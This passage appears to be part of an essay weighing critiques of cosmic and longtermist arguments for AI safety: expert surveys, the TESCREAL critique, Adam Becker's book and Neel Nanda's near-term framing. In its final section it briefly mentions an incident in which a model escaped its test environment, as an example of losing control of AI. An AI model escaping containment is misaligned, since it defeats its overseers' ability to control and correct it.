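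In 2022 Gates also interviewed about 100 AI researchers on their views of AI risk. Interviews can bring out objections that a seven-point scale misses, though the interviewer's choice of arguments shapes the answers. Neither project compared a cosmic argument with a near-term one, and by 2025 there was still little data on which safety arguments experts found most plausible. Researchers can dislike talk about extinction and still care about safety. In an earlier survey of 524 people who had published at two leading conferences, a strong majority wanted the field to give safety research more priority.

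### A survey that some researchers would not answer

In larger surveys, researchers are asked how dangerous AI is, and some object to the question. AI Impacts, where Katja Grace is lead researcher, ran the largest of these surveys. It invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 responded. Half of those who answered put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent or more.

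Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk, and doubted that most respondents had done one. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

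Grace replied that the public needs to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is reasonable, and a question isn't biased just because it begins with an assumption. Someone who sees a 40 per cent chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does, can honestly answer "10 per cent". But a journalist who reports that answer without the assumption misleads readers, because the person's overall estimate is 4 per cent.

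Nobody knows what the other 86 per cent of those invited would have said. Dietterich declined on principle, but Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who e-mail her. People with strong views in either direction could be over-represented among the respondents. Dietterich's complaint is also about superintelligence, not space. An AI researcher may already see the first premise of the cosmic case as the speculative part.

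### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind the visions

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the problem goes deeper than tone or evidence. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the news site Truthdig, its publisher recalled in the site's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope that humanity or its successors will spread through the universe and transform it.

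In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They traced the goal to these movements, whose values they traced to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread among people who build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers avoid accountability. They urged researchers to replace the pursuit of an all-purpose machine with tools for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that technology companies are investing heavily in AGI on the promise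 of utopia "any day now".

Their criticism is strongest against the idea of post-humanity. Bostrom counted it as a disaster if people survive but never become post-human, and anyone who wants to improve on humans has to decide which human traits are worth keeping. Eugenicists made such decisions with terrible results, so a reader from a group they targeted has good reason to ask who will make those decisions this time.

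The history is much weaker as an argument about risk. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists, but the statistics of correlation they developed still work. Whether a superintelligence would escape control depends on how engineers build and train it, regardless of what they have read. The acronym also groups people who want to build AGI quickly with people who want to stop them. Gebru and Torres's own recommendation is close to the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, whose religious signatories have no obvious attachment to cosmism. The critique fits SpaceX's share filing, with its references to the stars, much better than it fits that call.

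### Becker on physics and politics

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, attacked the same visions in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. In the Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025), he said that the technology billionaires who promote space colonies have little or no expertise in engineering or astrophysics, and that people should ignore them. Becker's arguments from physics are more useful than this objection, which doesn't apply to Tegmark and Rees because they are cosmologists.

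Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that if energy use keeps rising by 3 per cent a year, people will need all the energy available on Earth within a couple of centuries, all the Sun's output about 1,000 years later, and everything in the observable universe a few thousand years after that. A calculation from today's consumption of about 2 × 10^13 watts gives similar times.

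| Source of energy | Power in watts | Years until 3 per cent growth uses it all |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | about 300 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | about 1,040 |
| All starlight in the affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 | about 2,600 |

Growth would have to slow down long before the last row, because after 2,600 years ships from Earth could have travelled at most 2,600 light years, a short distance even within the Milky Way. Becker is therefore right that nobody can promise endless growth. But Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives doesn't depend on endless growth, since it is based on a fixed number of stars that burn out.

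Becker's case against settling Mars has the same limitation. Publishers Weekly's review of *More Everything Forever* summarizes his argument that difficulties such as extreme cold, low gravity and the lack of oxygen and water make repairing the Earth the better option. These are serious problems for human settlers, but they would hardly affect Tegmark's robot probes or Rees's post-humans, which is why both writers expect machines to go. An advocate who makes that reply gives up the familiar picture of people living on other worlds, and then has to show that the machines would be conscious.

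Becker turns from physics to ethics in the chapter on longtermism in *More Everything Forever*. Del Río Rodríguez (2025) reports in a forum review that Becker considers the wish to fill space with people imperialist and describes utilitarianism as a kind of "ethical Taylorism", after the engineer who timed factory workers to make them more efficient. Del Río Rodríguez, who rejects most of the book, objects that the charge of imperialism ignores the question of aliens. Imperialism requires someone to colonize, and searches for aliens have found no one so far.

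Becker also complains that once philosophers label a threat existential, no lesser threat can outweigh it, so climate change always ranks lower. One commenter on the review disputed this, arguing that a climate disaster with survivors would be a tenth as bad as extinction if it lowered humanity's chance of a good long-term future by a tenth, and would deserve equal attention if it were also ten times as likely. Even someone who counts every future life can therefore put climate change first. The two sides disagree more about those numbers than about the principle.

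The same commenter used space settlement to answer Thorstad. Becker quotes Thorstad as saying that humanity needs a yearly risk of extinction no higher than one in a billion to last a billion years. If ten independent settlements each face a 10 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 10 billion. But if there is a 1 per cent chance of a single disaster that destroys all of them, the total risk is still about 1 per cent. The commenter gave a hostile AI as an example of such a disaster.

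Becker's political arguments, which don't depend on whether superintelligence is possible, are harder to answer. He argues that climate change, inequality and the threat of nuclear war persist because of a lack of persuasion and fairness, not a lack of energy or intelligence. Altman has suggested building a superintelligence and asking it how to fix the climate. Becker replies that people already have most of the technology they need, and that a machine could impose the solution only by taking over the world. He also warns that whoever sets the terms of conversations about the future gains power in the present.

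But he also told Hendrix that AGI is "not coming", at least not in any meaningful way. The futurist David Wood shares Becker's view of space colonies and some of his distaste for longtermism, but disagrees with him about AI. Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, gave "three cheers" to the claim that technology leaders are naive about living on other planets. He accused Becker of assuming that engineers must understand and copy the human brain before they can build a superintelligence. Wood wrote that modern AI systems acquire abilities through training that nobody designed in detail, and that the danger comes from their growing ability to predict, plan and act, whether or not they think as people do.

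That is an opponent's summary of the book, and in the interview Becker gave other reasons, such as the vagueness of the term AGI. Still, Wood is right that Becker lets the billionaires' bad ideas about Mars discredit the warnings about AI that some of them also give. Wood found the same problem in Becker's treatment of Bostrom. Wood himself called Bostrom's past statements about race shocking, but they do not show that Bostrom is wrong about machines. This mistake is easy to make with the cosmic framing, because the same few people often present ideas about space and warnings about AI together.

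### The advice to leave the far future out

Some people who work on AI safety also want to leave the galaxies out of the argument. Neel Nanda, who had recently joined Anthropic, made this case to fellow effective altruists in a 2022 blog post, *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. He wrote that he was highly sceptical of adding up the value of all possible lives, cared more about people alive now than about distant generations, and didn't really consider himself a longtermist. He worked on AI safety anyway because he put the chance that AI would cause extinction in his lifetime at 10 to 20 per cent, and he thought even 1 per cent would justify that choice.

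With about eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, or 30 million over 50 years at that rate. AI is therefore a larger threat than malaria to living people if its chance of killing everyone over the same period is above roughly 0.4 per cent. A donor would also have to ask which danger is easier to reduce.

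Nanda left out astronomical waste because, he wrote, the claim about AI is already strange and each further premise may lose more listeners. Amodei and those who drafted the open letters seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Nanda acknowledged that his advice depends on his estimate of the danger. If someone thinks AI has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, the expected loss is 8,000 living people, and AI risk can compete with malaria as a priority only if future generations are counted too.

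He also claimed that his disagreements with longtermists made basically no important difference to what he did. That may be true of his own research on how AI models function internally, but it is less true of policy. He cared almost as much about the collapse of civilization as about extinction, whereas a longtermist would pay far more for a refuge that saved a few thousand people. In Bostrom's models of the timing of superintelligence, which count only existing people, the best delay is much shorter than the cosmic argument implies.

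In the forum discussion of Nanda's post *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, one reader said that a pitch about AI and pandemics leaves out much of the reasoning that makes them the best problems to work on, and leaves effective altruists with other priorities "out in the cold". Nanda called this fair, but answered that most people who write such pitches are longtermists already trying to recruit for those causes. He had conceded in the post that a movement built on his simpler argument might fail to notice the next great problem.

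In the discussion of Gates and Burns's study, one commenter was frightened by the idea of choosing arguments because they convince people rather than because they are true. Another replied that nobody had proposed saying anything false, and that a speaker could sensibly start with the points a listener finds easiest. Nanda avoids the problem because the near-term argument is what motivates him. An advocate who hides that their real motive is the fate of the galaxies risks looking evasive when somebody finds the older essays.

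### What faster AI progress has changed

In 2017 Rose wrote that no one really knew whether a machine would ever develop general-purpose intelligence. By December 2026, AI systems could do many kinds of skilled intellectual work, often with little supervision. That has weakened only some of the criticism.

| Doubt | Raised by | After the progress made by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can't learn much about the world from text alone | Impett | Much weaker |
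| AI won't carry skills from one subject to another far better than people do | Hanson | Weaker, though current systems train on far more data than he was discussing |
| Nobody knows how to build a general AI | Becker | Much weaker |
| Warnings of extinction don't say how it would happen | van Erven | Somewhat weaker |
| People can't live well on Mars | Becker | Unchanged |
| Huge numbers of possible lives shouldn't outweigh present needs | Becker | Unchanged |
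| Plans for post-humans repeat the errors of eugenics | Gebru and Torres | Unchanged |

Van Erven's complaint is only somewhat weaker, because a capable AI system is not necessarily dangerous. The Hugging Face incident, in which a model escaped its test environment, shows one way people could lose control of an AI, but not how such a system would kill everyone. Dietterich's request for a careful analysis of each risk is more urgent now that the systems are powerful.

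People can also accept that AI is progressing and still suspect companies of exaggerating. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that firms constantly present AGI as imminent, which makes the present course of AI look inevitable and biases the debate about its effects on society. Even accurate forecasts can serve the interests of the companies that make them.

Progress in AI could ease some of the doubts about settling other galaxies. Tegmark expected a superintelligence to invent whatever technology star travel still lacks, so each advance in automated research makes his engineering proposals a little more believable. But no one has yet used AI to send a self-copying probe to an asteroid, show that a computer can feel anything, or settle whether unborn people count morally.

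Higher estimates of AI risk have made the cosmic argument less necessary. When Bostrom wrote *Astronomical Waste* in 2003, most people would have put the chance of an AI catastrophe in their lifetime close to zero, and so small a chance could seem important only if the loss were immense. Anyone who now accepts Nanda's figure of 1 per cent can justify the same concern about AI by counting only the people already alive.
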